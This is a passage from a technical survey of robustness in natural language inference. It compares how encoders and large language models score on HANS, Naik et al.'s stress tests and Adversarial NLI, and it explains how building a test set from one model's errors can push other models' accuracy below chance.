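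The evidence from newer language models concerns only their internal representations. Rizwan and colleagues trained probes to recover each word piece from its representation. The probes did best in the early layers and worst around the middle of the network. Yet in those middle layers, sentences with shared words were especially likely to be closer together than true paraphrases. Shared words can therefore affect how close two sentences' representations are, even where a probe has trouble recovering the individual words.

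Joshi and colleagues point out that it is harder to test whether a decision depends too much on overlap. Changing the shared words in an entailment pair usually changes the correct label too, so a model that changes its answer may be right to do so. HANS keeps the overlap complete and varies the label, but this requires changing something else in the sentences, such as the construction. A model may then fail because of the new construction rather than the overlap.

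## Stress tests and Adversarial NLI

If the flat-then-rising curve reflects how pretrained models learn inference in general, it should also appear on test sets that share neither HANS's templates nor its focus on word order. Researchers have tested the same encoders on two such collections. The stress tests consist of ordinary MNLI pairs altered by rule and newly generated pairs, while Adversarial NLI consists of pairs that people wrote to fool a particular model.

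### Six stress tests

In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) read 100 errors made by one of the best MNLI models of the time. They attributed 29% of the errors to word overlap, 13% to negation words, 5% to antonyms and 4% to numbers. They then wrote programs that produce thousands of pairs for each difficulty.

| Test | Change | Example | Correct label |
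|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | Replace a word of an MNLI sentence with its antonym | "I love the Cinderella story." → "I hate the Cinderella story." | Always contradiction |
| Numerical reasoning | Change a number in a sentence from an algebra problem, or add "more than" or "less than" | 350 pounds of cement → less than 750 pounds | All three |
| Word overlap | Add a tautology to the hypothesis | "and true is true" | Same as before |
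| Negation | Add a tautology with "not" to the hypothesis | "and false is not true" | Same as before |
| Length mismatch | Add a tautology to the premise five times | "and true is true", repeated | Same as before |
| Spelling errors | Misspell one word | "teh" for "the" | Same as before |

The name of the word-overlap test is confusing because the added words reduce the overlap between premise and hypothesis, whereas in HANS the overlap is complete. Three people checked 100 pairs from each of the two tests that have newly generated labels. At least two of them agreed with the label on 86% of the antonym pairs and 91% of the number pairs.

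Naik and colleagues tested six models without BERT-style pretraining. All six compress each sentence into a single vector, then compare the two vectors. BiLSTMs are recurrent networks that read a sentence in both directions.

| Model | MNLI | Antonyms | Numbers | Word overlap | Negation | Length | Spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 63.5 | 6.3 | 30.3 | 53.6 | 43.7 | 48.0 | 60.3 |
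| BiLSTM | 70.2 | 13.2 | 31.3 | 57.0 | 51.4 | 49.7 | 65.0 |
| InferSent | 70.3 | 14.4 | 28.8 | 50.0 | 46.8 | 58.7 | 58.3 |
| RiverCorners | 71.3 | 36.4 | 30.2 | 53.7 | 49.5 | 48.6 | 66.6 |
| BiLSTM with gated attention | 73.7 | 11.6 | 30.3 | 58.3 | 52.4 | 63.7 | 68.3 |
| Stacked BiLSTM | 74.2 | 15.1 | 21.2 | 47.2 | 39.5 | 48.2 | 51.1 |

The antonym test resembles the non-entailment half of HANS. Its sentence pairs differ in one word and are all contradictions, so a model that predicts "entailment" whenever two sentences share most of their words scores close to 0%, below the 33% expected from random guessing. On average, 86% of the models' errors on this test were wrong predictions of entailment.

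No model beats guessing on the number test, and the stacked BiLSTM, the best of the six on MNLI, does worst. Naik and colleagues trace most of the errors of this model and the plain BiLSTM to word overlap, and most of the rest to the phrases "more than" and "less than", which crowdworkers often used to write contradictions in MNLI. Relying on both cues can push a model's accuracy below chance. For example, a model that answers "contradiction" when the hypothesis adds one of these phrases and "entailment" otherwise would score about 17%. It would get every entailed pair wrong, because those hypotheses always add such a phrase, and every neutral pair wrong, because those are entailed pairs in reverse order. The only pairs it would get right are the half of the contradictions whose hypotheses add a phrase.

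### Stress-test scores of pretrained models

Zhou and colleagues ran the same tests on the eight models they evaluated on HANS, with ten runs of each. They trained the models on SNLI and MNLI together and generally used the versions of the tests built from MNLI's mismatched genres, so their scores are not strictly comparable with those of Naik and colleagues.

| Model | MNLI | Antonyms | Numbers | Word overlap | Negation | Length | Spelling |
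|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 77.4 | 53.2 | 21.0 | 58.0 | 51.6 | 74.2 | 69.3 |
| ESIM with ELMo | 79.8 | 54.4 | 21.0 | 58.4 | 52.8 | 76.3 | 74.0 |
| BERT-base | 84.7 | 65.0 | 39.0 | 59.6 | 55.4 | 81.8 | 76.9 |
| BERT-large | 86.6 | 72.3 | 49.6 | 64.5 | 62.3 | 84.2 | 79.3 |
| XLNet-base | 86.8 | 75.7 | 40.3 | 63.7 | 57.2 | 84.4 | 80.3 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.6 | 73.8 | 52.8 | 63.4 | 57.4 | 85.1 | 82.0 |
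| XLNet-large | 89.5 | 84.3 | 62.1 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 87.3 | 84.3 |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.0 | 79.0 | 61.3 | 63.1 | 60.0 | 87.7 | 85.7 |

The number test comes closest to the HANS curve. Across both tables, its scores stay between 21% and 31% while MNLI accuracy rises from 63.5% to 79.8%. From the model at 79.8% to RoBERTa-large, Zhou and colleagues measured a gain of 40 points on the number test and 10 on MNLI. That is about 3.9 points per MNLI point, compared with 2.5 for HANS over the same range. The standard deviation between runs on the number test reaches 5 points, which makes close comparisons unreliable but is small compared with the 40-point gain.

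The length mismatch and spelling error tests follow a very different pattern. Between the same two models, accuracy on each rises by about 1.1 points per MNLI point, and RoBERTa-large scores only 2 to 4 points below its MNLI accuracy. The slopes for negation (0.7) and word overlap (0.5) are lower. All four tests behave much more like a new sample of MNLI, with a constant or growing gap below MNLI accuracy, than like HANS.

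The antonym results are less clear. Five of the six sentence encoders score between 6% and 15%, and among the pretrained models, antonym accuracy rises by 2.4 points for each point of MNLI accuracy. But ESIM, which has no pretraining beyond its word vectors, gets 53%. It compares individual words across the two sentences, which should help it notice that "love" has become "hate", and it was also trained on SNLI. The training data may matter a lot. Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020), in *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, fine-tuned the large versions of BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa on MNLI and got antonym scores 8 to 15 points lower than those of Zhou and colleagues, although the MNLI accuracies were within a point of each other. Their RoBERTa scored 63.9% on antonyms and their BERT 64.6%, even though RoBERTa was four points ahead on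 MNLI.

Averaging over the stress tests hides these differences. *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems* (Chien and Kalita, 2019) averaged accuracy over every test except numerical reasoning. ESIM scored 68.4% and BERT-large 77.2%, a gain of 8.8 points, compared with 9.0 on MNLI. On the lexical-overlap non-entailments in HANS, ESIM got 2% right and BERT-large 83%. Chien and Kalita conclude that the stress tests are not targeted well enough to separate strong models. That is fair for the average but not for the numerical reasoning test, which they left out.

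### Distractions that keep the label

A harmless addition to an MNLI pair leaves most of the original problem in place. A model that could classify the pair before can usually still do so, and a model that improves on MNLI therefore improves on the distracted version as well. Suppose that the addition makes a model fall back on "neutral" for a share *d* of the pairs, whatever their correct label. A third of those answers are right by luck, so

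$$\text{accuracy with distraction} = (1-d)\cdot \text{MNLI accuracy} + \frac{d}{3}$$

For a fixed *d*, this is a straight line with slope 1 − *d*. With *d* = 0.45, a model with 77% on MNLI would score 57% and one with 90% would score 65%. The line is nearly flat only when *d* is close to 1.

The assumption that models fall back to "neutral" is realistic for the older ones. In Naik and colleagues' results, false neutrals make up 38.5% of the BiLSTM's errors on the MNLI development set and 83.2% on the word-overlap test. The formula also fits the later models surprisingly well. Solving it for *d* with Zhou and colleagues' word-overlap scores gives values between 0.39 and 0.49 for all eight models, with no clear trend from ESIM to RoBERTa-large. On this reading, pretraining did little to make models ignore the tautology, and their scores rose because they were better at the underlying pairs.

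The reason a tautology lowers accuracy so much is uncertain. Naik and colleagues attribute the drop to lower word overlap. But when Aspillaga and colleagues added "and true is true" to the hypothesis up to five times, XLNet lost about 20 points with one copy, then recovered almost completely with more copies. Each copy lowers the overlap further, so accuracy should have kept falling if overlap were the cause. A model can also learn to ignore one addition without learning to ignore additions in general. When Naik and colleagues trained the BiLSTM on pairs with "and false is not true", it scored 68.9% on test pairs with the same addition, but 49.0% when the addition was "green is not red".

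Aspillaga and colleagues also report that BERT and XLNet mostly mistook entailment for neutral on the two tests that lengthen the hypothesis, while RoBERTa mostly did the reverse. On numbers, RoBERTa did best on neutral pairs, whereas XLNet did best on entailments. Swapping the two labels in the error analysis would produce both reversals, so the apparent difference in strategy may not be real.

Little of what a model learns from most MNLI pairs helps with the antonym and number tests, whereas more of it helps with the distraction tests. A model can get better at paraphrases, negation and topic without learning that 350 is less than 750. Its score on the number test then stays at the level its shortcuts produce until it learns to compare quantities, much as HANS accuracy stays at 50% until a model uses word order.

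Extra training data can raise accuracy on a stress test with almost no change on MNLI. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) compares two RoBERTa models, one of which was also trained on the paper's new dataset, where many pairs depend on numbers. The model with the extra data scored 80.6% on the number test and the other scored 62.1%, while their MNLI accuracies were 91.0% and 90.6%. The extra data made no difference on the word-overlap test. Nie and colleagues tuned both models on the development part of each stress test, so the stress-test scores are probably higher than plain MNLI training would give.

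### How people wrote Adversarial NLI

That dataset, Adversarial NLI (ANLI), is also a test in its own right. The collection worked as follows:

1. A crowdworker saw a passage of several sentences, which serves as the premise, and a target label.
2. The worker wrote a hypothesis with that label, and a trained model classified the pair.
3. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones.
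4. If the model was wrong, two other people labelled the pair, with a third to settle disagreements.
5. Pairs that fooled the model and whose label the checkers confirmed could enter the development and test sets. Pairs that the model got right went into the training set only.

The researchers did this in three rounds, with stronger models each time. Round 1 used BERT-large, fine-tuned on SNLI and MNLI. Round 2 used a group of RoBERTa models with different seeds, which were also trained on round 1 and on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. The program picked one of the group at random for each attempt, so that workers could not exploit the quirks of a single model. Round 3 used RoBERTa models that were also trained on round 2, and it added passages from news, fiction, speech transcripts and instruction guides to the Wikipedia passages of the earlier rounds.

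The models became harder to fool after round 1. Confirmed errors made up 18.3% of all pairs collected in that round, 8.1% in round 2 and 8.6% in round 3. The test sets for the three rounds contain 1,000, 1,000 and 1,200 pairs, with nearly equal numbers of each label, so guessing scores about 33%.

| Model and training data | MNLI | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI and MNLI (opponent in round 1) | 86.7 | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 |
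| RoBERTa, SNLI and MNLI | 90.8 | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 |
| RoBERTa, with FEVER added | 90.6 | 54.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 |
| RoBERTa, with round 1 added (opponent in round 2) | 90.9 | 68.7 | 19.3 | 22.0 |
| RoBERTa, with round 2 added (opponent in round 3) | 91.0 | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4 |
| RoBERTa, with round 3 added | 91.0 | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |

The round 2 test consists of the hypotheses that RoBERTa got wrong, out of all those that people wrote to fool it. RoBERTa's accuracy on all of these hypotheses was much higher than its 20% score on the test.

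### How keeping errors pushes scores below chance

Suppose workers write 1,000 pairs and the opponent model gets 800 right. The researchers keep the other 200 as the test set. The table shows what different models would score on that set.

| Model | Errors on all 1,000 pairs | Errors on the 200 kept | Accuracy on all pairs | Accuracy on the kept pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 667 | 133 | 33% | 33% |
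| The opponent itself | 200 | 200 | 80% | 0% |
| The same kind of model, new seed | 200 | 160 | 80% | 20% |
| A better model of a related kind | 150 | 140 | 85% | 30% |
| A better model with unrelated errors | 150 | 30 | 85% | 85% |

The opponent scores 0% by construction. Any other model's score depends on how many of the opponent's errors it repeats:

$$\text{accuracy on kept pairs} = 1 - P(\text{model wrong} \mid \text{opponent wrong})$$

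With three balanced labels, a model scores below chance on the kept pairs when it repeats more than two thirds of the opponent's errors. Guessing scores 33% on both the full set and the kept pairs. The opponent retrained with a new seed scores 80% on the full set but 20% on the kept pairs, and a better related model scores 85% and 30%. Keeping only the opponent's errors can therefore by itself make accuracy fall and then rise, even though each model is better than the one before.

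Models of the same kind repeat each other's errors at about this rate. Any two of the 100 BERT-base runs of McCoy and colleagues gave the same label to 93.1% of the MNLI development pairs on average, and each run was wrong on about 16%. If two runs are equally accurate, each can be right where the other is wrong on at most half of the remaining 6.9%, or about 3.5% of all pairs. On a test made only of one run's errors, the other would therefore score at most 3.5/16, or about 22%, even though the pairs were not written to fool either run. The RoBERTa opponents score 19.3% and 20.4% on their own rounds, where the model originally fooled was often one trained from a different seed.

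The ANLI results show selection even more directly. RoBERTa beats BERT by 48 points on round 1, where workers attacked BERT, but loses by 3.5 and 6.7 points on rounds 2 and 3, where they attacked RoBERTa. General difficulty can't explain this reversal. Adding round 1 to RoBERTa's training data raises its round 1 score by 15 points but lowers its round 2 score by 5, because workers attacked the resulting model in round 2.

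### The V-shaped curve of Yuan and colleagues

In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that accuracy on all three ANLI rounds first fell and then rose as MNLI accuracy increased. This analysis was part of BOSS, a benchmark of 20 datasets that tests how well models perform on unfamiliar data. To get MNLI accuracies from about 30% to 90%, they fine-tuned three sizes of T5, a Google model that treats every task as turning one text into another, and varied the number of training examples, training steps and trainable parameters.

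As MNLI accuracy grows, ANLI accuracy first declines slowly, then rises more steeply, staying between roughly 28% and 38%. On 3,200 test pairs, sampling error has a standard deviation of about 0.8 points near chance, so a ten-point range is more than noise. The shape is less certain than the range because Yuan and colleagues removed outliers by hand before fitting two straight lines.

They explain the V-shaped accuracy curve by a "distractor task" in the data, an idea taken from work on U-shaped scaling. For NLI, they identify this task as detecting word overlap or other misleading regularities. On their account, models of medium ability do worse on the true task because they get better at the distractor task, while more capable models learn to ignore it.

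The number stress test supports part of this. Scores drop from about 30% to 21% among the older models, then rise to 61% with RoBERTa-large. Nobody had selected those pairs by a model's errors, so two misleading cues are enough to take a model below chance. In ANLI, too, seeing both texts lowers accuracy. RoBERTa trained on SNLI and MNLI gets 25.4% and 22.1% on rounds 2 and 3, but a version that sees only the hypothesis gets 29.4% and 32.2%. The full model could be comparing the two texts in a misleading way, or it could be repeating the opponent models' errors, which a model without the premise is less able to do.

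But word overlap alone is too narrow an explanation. In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020), a linguist labelled each of the 3,200 development pairs with the kinds of reasoning that decide it. A pair could have several labels.

| Kind of reasoning | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, dates and ages | 40.8 | 38.5 | 20.3 |
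| Negation, comparison, "and", "or" and similar | 31.4 | 41.2 | 50.2 |
| Who or what a name or pronoun refers to | 24.5 | 29.4 | 27.5 |
| Word order, implied meaning, wordplay | 29.5 | 29.1 | 25.6 |
| Facts and plausibility beyond the text | 58.4 | 62.7 | 63.9 |

One hypothesis, for example, gives a film's age as both 41 and 15 years, which is correct because the 2004 film is a remake of a 1978 film with the same title. Ignoring word overlap would not be enough to get this right. Number reasoning may have dropped in round 3 because the opponent model had learned from the earlier rounds, but the new passages also contain fewer numbers.

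Yuan and colleagues also found a V on two other NLI test sets. Error selection explains the V less easily on ContractNLI than on the other set, because ContractNLI's text comes from ordinary legal contracts. But its labels are unbalanced, which allows a simpler explanation. In the same paper, two different untuned models both score exactly 46.29% on it, and one of them drops to 11.24% after training on five examples. The most likely reason is that each model gave every pair the same label, and that 46.29% and 11.24% are the shares of two of the labels. If so, a model's accuracy can change by 35 points just because it switches from one label to another, and such shifts may have produced the V on ContractNLI. Measuring accuracy separately for each label would test this.

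Error selection explains more of the ANLI evidence than a distractor does. It accounts for the zero on round 1, the scores near 20% on rounds 2 and 3, and the reversal between BERT and RoBERTa. It also fits the shallow dip for T5, which was never an opponent and probably shares fewer errors with the BERT and RoBERTa opponents than other BERT and RoBERTa models do. A distractor alone does not explain why a model does worst on the round collected against it. Both explanations could still be true, since misleading cues may be why models make the same errors.

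Researchers could separate the two explanations by using the pairs that failed to fool the opponent, which are in ANLI's training set. After having people check the labels, they could mix these pairs with the test pairs in the original proportions and plot the T5 models' accuracy again. If the dip disappeared, selection caused it. If accuracy still fell while MNLI accuracy rose, the passages and hypotheses themselves would have to contain a distractor.

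### Larger models on Adversarial NLI

The upper arm of the V continues beyond T5-large. In the experiments of Yuan and colleagues, T5-large scored 89.4% on MNLI and 36.2% on ANLI. T5-3B, with 3 billion parameters, scored only 1.2 points higher on MNLI (90.6%) but almost 10 points higher on ANLI (46.0%). GPT-3.5-turbo, which they prompted without fine-tuning, scored 46.8% on ANLI but just 68.8% on MNLI. Models that have not been fine-tuned on MNLI can therefore lie far from the curve of those that have.

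Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, tested six base models, which had not been further trained to follow instructions, on the development set of round 3. The largest was Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. Without worked examples in the prompt, all six did poorly. With examples, the larger ones far outperformed a fine-tuned BERT, but none exceeded 70% accuracy. Faulty labels are unlikely to explain these scores, since the linguist who annotated the development sets disagreed with only 2.2% of the labels in round 3.

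Madaan and colleagues also followed a 70-billion-parameter model through pretraining. Its ANLI accuracy started to improve after about 250 billion tokens and passed the fine-tuned BERT's after 500 billion. These results show ANLI accuracy against training time rather than MNLI accuracy, so they neither confirm nor contradict the V.

The models of 2025 and 2026 are much stronger than these, so 70% is a 2024 score, not a current limit. ANLI's selection effect has probably weakened too, because a test made from the errors of BERT and RoBERTa lowers a newer model's score only to the extent that the model still makes the same errors.

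### Which construction gives which shape

The curve on a test set depends largely on how its makers chose the pairs:

| Construction | Accuracy as MNLI accuracy rises | Test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Add something harmless to ordinary pairs and keep their labels | Roughly a straight line, sometimes shallow | Length mismatch, spelling errors, word overlap, negation |
| Write new pairs on which a known shortcut fails | Flat, then rising steeply | HANS, numerical reasoning, less clearly antonyms |
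| Keep the pairs that a similar model got wrong | Falling to or below chance, then rising | ANLI |

The level of the flat part depends on the mix of labels. It is 50% on HANS because half the pairs are entailments. On the antonym test, which has no entailments, most sentence encoders score between 6% and 15%, well below chance. On the number test, the level is between 21% and 31%. The boundary between the last two shapes is not strict, because a second misleading cue can turn a flat stretch into a dip, as the number test shows.

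The point at which accuracy starts to rise depends on the knowledge a test requires. Chien and Kalita also used a test that replaces one word of a sentence, so most words still match but the meaning may change. ESIM scored 65.6% on it, BERT-base 92.2% and BERT-large 94.2%. BERT-base therefore had little left to gain on this test of word meaning, while on HANS it still got fewer than 10% of the subsequence and constituent non-entailments right.

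## Large language models on HANS

The encoder results end with RoBERTa-large, which has 355 million parameters. Among researchers who tested models with billions of parameters, some fine-tuned on all of MNLI, as with the encoders, some used at most 1,000 labelled pairs, and some only prompted the model. Scores from these methods should not be plotted on one curve, because only full fine-tuning gives a model the same NLI training as BERT.

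### Fine-tuning on all of MNLI

*Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* evaluates 19 models of up to 13 billion parameters, fine-tuned on MNLI and several other corpora. Among models with at least 85% in-distribution accuracy, the best HANS scores were 98.9% on the lexical-overlap group, 71.2% on the constituent group and 70.3% on the subsequence group. The groups are equal in size, so no model in this set can exceed 80.1% overall. The paper also lists 98.9% for HANS as a whole, which matches the lexical-overlap score and cannot be the average of the three groups.

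A model about 35 times as large as RoBERTa-large did no better overall than RoBERTa-large, which reached 80.0% in the experiments of Bhargava and colleagues. The larger model nearly solved the lexical-overlap group, but on the constituent group the best model is only about a percentage point ahead of Tu and colleagues' RoBERTa-base.

The paper also examines which robustness tests still distinguish between fine-tuned models. It treats a test as uninformative once some model scores above 90% in-distribution and loses no more than 3 points on the test. Fourteen combinations of training and test data meet that condition, as does HANS's lexical-overlap group. Accuracy still drops sharply on HANS's other two groups, on Adversarial NLI, and on a version of SNLI with small edits that change the label.

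Better training data helped, although increasing model size had not. The researchers also trained T5-11B on WANLI, an NLI corpus that crowdworkers and a language model wrote together. After this training, T5-11B's in-distribution accuracy was only 78.3%, but it did not drop much on any of the three HANS groups.

Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on between 5,000 and 391,722 MNLI pairs, then on up to 73,080 pairs that another copy of Llama-2-7B had written. They expected the synthetic pairs to raise MNLI accuracy and lower HANS accuracy. This pattern was clear only in the model first fine-tuned on 20,000 MNLI pairs. In most settings, though, further training on real MNLI pairs raised HANS accuracy more, or lowered it less, than training on synthetic pairs did.

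Their counts suggest why the effect was small:

| Pairs with complete word overlap | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Share that are entailments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2,139 | 69 | 172 | 90% |
| Synthetic pairs | 24,360 | 690 | 1,504 | 92% |

The synthetic data contain more overlap of every kind than MNLI does, but overlap predicts entailment only slightly better in the synthetic data. The count of 241 counterexamples in MNLI is close to the 261 that McCoy and colleagues found and well below the 727 that Tu and colleagues found.

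Zhang and Pavlick then built a deliberately biased training set in which every entailment has complete lexical overlap and no other pair does. Training on it drove accuracy on the lexical-overlap non-entailments towards zero. So a model with 7 billion parameters can still learn the shortcut if it predicts the training labels well enough.

### Fine-tuning on a few examples

*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni and colleagues) covers two families of text-generating models, Meta's OPT and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo2. The researchers tuned each model three times on 128 MNLI pairs, using low-rank adaptation, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. The models answered by predicting "Yes" or "No" as the next word, so they needed no new classifier.

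With all neutral pairs removed, chance accuracy is 50% on MNLI as well as on HANS, so these MNLI scores are not comparable with scores on the usual three-label version. A model that separates entailment from contradiction perfectly but never recognizes a neutral pair would score 100% without the neutral pairs and 67% with them.

| Model | MNLI without neutral pairs | HANS | HANS after tuning on SNLI instead |
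|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 2.7 billion parameters | 81.6 | 51.7 ± 2.9 | 51.4 ± 1.4 |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | 84.7 | 55.5 ± 7.8 | 54.9 ± 2.4 |
| OPT, 13 billion | 87.3 | 57.0 ± 7.3 | 53.4 ± 3.0 |
| OPT, 30 billion | 89.0 | 59.3 ± 6.2 | 58.8 ± 5.6 |
| OLMo2, 7 billion | 75.1 | 52.7 ± 2.2 | 61.8 ± 3.1 |
| OLMo2, 13 billion | 61.2 | 51.3 ± 2.5 | 57.3 ± 3.2 |
| OLMo2, 32 billion | 87.4 | 61.5 ± 7.4 | 66.7 ± 2.7 |

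Sorted by MNLI accuracy, the seven models show a faint flat-then-rising curve. HANS accuracy stays between 51% and 53% as MNLI accuracy rises from 61% to 82%, then reaches 55% to 62% as MNLI accuracy rises from 85% to 89%. However, results vary too much between runs to show where the rise begins. OLMo2 also does better on HANS at every size after tuning on SNLI, so the choice of 128 examples matters about as much as model size.

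The recipe comes from Mosbach and colleagues' 2023 comparison of few-shot fine-tuning with in-context learning, which puts the labelled examples in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. They found that fine-tuned models could generalize well to unfamiliar test sets, but that accuracy on those sets was unstable during training. The newer study reproduces these swings for OPT but not for OLMo2, so few-shot fine-tuning does not always cause them.

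Newer models tuned on a somewhat larger sample score much higher. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 1,000 MNLI pairs. They merged neutral and contradiction into one label, which also makes MNLI easier because confusing the two no longer counts as an error.

| Model | Training | MNLI, two labels | HANS entailment | HANS non-entailment | HANS overall |
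|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary | 92.0 | 99.9 | 39.2 | 69.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Warning in the prompt | 91.7 | 98.9 | 42.3 | 70.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Contrasting instructions | 91.5 | 98.7 | 47.5 | 73.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Ordinary | 92.8 | 99.2 | 45.1 | 72.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Warning in the prompt | 92.8 | 99.5 | 43.4 | 71.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Contrasting instructions | 92.9 | 99.0 | 50.3 | 74.7 |

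Training the model with a warning not to infer entailment from shared words hardly helps. The last method also shows the model each pair with the opposite advice, to rely on shared words, and lowers the probability of the correct answer in that case. This adds 5 to 8 points on the non-entailments.

Pretraining might help a model learn from rare counterexamples, or it might change which rule the model prefers from the start. The ordinary scores favour the second explanation, unless the newer models had already learned from NLI data during earlier training. A random sample of 1,000 MNLI pairs contains on average fewer than one complete-overlap counterexample by the counts above, or about two by Tu and colleagues' count. Yet both models get about 40% of the HANS non-entailments right, with almost no loss on the entailments. McCoy and colleagues' BERT-base trained on hundreds of counterexamples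 and got 12% of the non-entailments right.

### Correlations between test sets

A single HANS score would be more informative if models that do well on HANS also did well on other unfamiliar data. Simple correlations can't establish this, because accuracy on most tests rises as a model learns the task. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* therefore uses partial correlations, which measure how accuracy on two tests is related after controlling for MNLI accuracy.

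For each test set *d*, the researchers fitted a curve *f* that predicts accuracy on *d* from MNLI accuracy, using checkpoints saved during fine-tuning. The residual at checkpoint *t* is the difference between the measured and the predicted accuracy, and the partial correlation compares the residuals of two test sets:

$$e_t^{d} = s_t^{d} - f^{d}(s_t^{\text{MNLI}}), \qquad \rho^{d_1,d_2} = \text{corr}(e^{d_1}, e^{d_2})$$

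Suppose that MNLI accuracy at one checkpoint predicts 55% on HANS and 52% on Adversarial NLI, and that the model scores 58% and 50%. The residuals are +3 and −2 points. If the residuals usually have opposite signs across checkpoints, the partial correlation between the two accuracies is negative, even if both rise over the whole run.

The fitted curves can bend, which matters for HANS because accuracy on it stays flat and then rises. A straight line would leave residuals that follow the shape of the curve, so the residuals of two tests could correlate just because their curves bend in the same place. However, straight lines gave similar results.

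The partial correlations between test sets showed no stable pattern. Two test sets could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another. The correlations did not become stronger with model size, and tuning on SNLI instead of MNLI made no systematic difference.

Average scores show the same inconsistency. OPT with 30 billion parameters and OLMo2 with 32 billion score within two points of each other on MNLI and about two points apart on HANS. But OPT is 21 points ahead on SciTail, which is built from science exam questions, while OLMo2 is 15 points ahead on Adversarial NLI and 18 on PAWS.

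There is reason for some caution about the partial correlations. Neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other, so the three runs supply far fewer independent observations than checkpoints, and strong correlations of either sign can arise by chance. Many of these models also stay near 50% on HANS, where the residuals may be mostly noise. The study gives good reason not to treat a HANS gain as a sign of general robustness, but it doesn't show that HANS and the other tests measure unrelated abilities.

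### Prompting

A prompted model is not fine-tuned on MNLI for the test, so its MNLI score no longer measures in-distribution accuracy. There is therefore no particular reason to expect the encoder curve to continue.

*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* shows how far prompted models can depart from it. The MNLI scores below use three labels, and the HANS scores are means over the three groups.

| Model | Prompt | MNLI | HANS entailment | HANS non-entailment | HANS overall |
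|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat-70B | Instruction only | 57.7 | 68.8 | 43.1 | 56.0 |
| Llama-2-Chat-70B | Three MNLI examples | 57.8 | 99.8 | 2.8 | 51.3 |
| Llama-2-Chat-70B | Step-by-step reasoning | 60.3 | 72.0 | 46.6 | 59.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Instruction only | 49.4 | 53.5 | 82.0 | 67.8 |
| Mistral-7B | Three MNLI examples | 63.9 | 76.6 | 63.5 | 70.0 |
| Mistral-7B | Step-by-step reasoning | 69.6 | 77.1 | 72.2 | 74.7 |
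| GPT-4 | Instruction only | 85.6 | 96.4 | 84.5 | 90.5 |
| GPT-4 | Three MNLI examples | 83.9 | 94.0 | 87.5 | 90.8 |
| GPT-4 | Step-by-step reasoning | 81.3 | 96.0 | 85.1 | 90.6 |

Mistral-7B scores 68% on HANS but only 49% on MNLI. Any fine-tuned encoder with MNLI accuracy that low would be at chance on HANS. Adding three MNLI examples to Llama-2-Chat-70B's prompt leaves its MNLI accuracy unchanged but reduces its non-entailment accuracy on HANS from 43% to 3%. Changing the prompt can therefore lower a model's HANS accuracy without changing its MNLI accuracy, much as longer fine-tuning raised HANS accuracy for BERT-base.

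The paper concludes that larger models rely more on shortcuts when the prompt contains examples. In the Llama-2-Chat family, non-entailment accuracy with three examples is 56%, 24% and 3% for the models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Overall accuracy changes much less, from 57% to 58% and then 51%. The smallest model gets only 59% of the entailments right, so its higher non-entailment accuracy mostly reflects a weaker tendency to answer "entailment".

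Asking models to write out their reasoning doesn't reliably remove the shortcut either. In one case, Gemini-Pro wrote out its steps for "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" and concluded that the professor had recommended the bankers, because the words matched. With the same kind of prompt, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 80% to 94% on the constituent non-entailments but fell from 74% to 61% on the subsequence ones.

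The source of the examples may also matter. The base models that Madaan and colleagues tested did poorly on HANS without examples, improved sharply with one, and levelled off at around ten, as they did on Adversarial NLI. If the HANS examples came from HANS itself, they could have shown the models its sentence patterns, which MNLI examples do not show.

*When Does Meaning Backfire?* shows that a prompt can raise GPT-4o's HANS accuracy without improving its inference in general. Asked for a plain yes or no, GPT-4o scored 91% on MNLI and 82% on HANS. Adding meaning graphs of both sentences to the prompt raised its HANS score to 87% but lowered its MNLI score to 75%. The graphs made GPT-4o answer "no" on 1,759 more pairs in HANS and 2,274 more in MNLI. The accuracy figures imply that most of the extra "no" answers were correct on HANS, but more than four in five were wrong on MNLI. The graphs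 exaggerate small differences in wording, which often affect the answer in HANS but frequently do not in MNLI.

GPT-4o's accuracy of 82% is lower than the older GPT-4's roughly 90%, but the two studies used different prompts and answer options, so they don't show that the newer model is worse.

### MNLI accuracy of current models

MNLI accuracy has also become a poor measure of inference ability in strong prompted models. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) tested eight language models in November 2026. Their MNLI scores ranged from 67.2% for Muse Glimmer 30B to 89.3% for OLMo 3 32B. Grok 4.7, a reasoning model, scored 71.8%.

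The same eight models scored between 93% and 98% on 148 new pairs written to avoid the best-known cues that reveal the label in MNLI, such as negation in contradictions. Grok 4.7 scored 93.9%. The new pairs are easier in one respect, because Talman and Chatzikyriakidis kept only those on which human readers agreed with the intended label. Even so, the gap of more than 20 points between the two sets suggests that a low MNLI score can have causes other than an inability to draw inferences.

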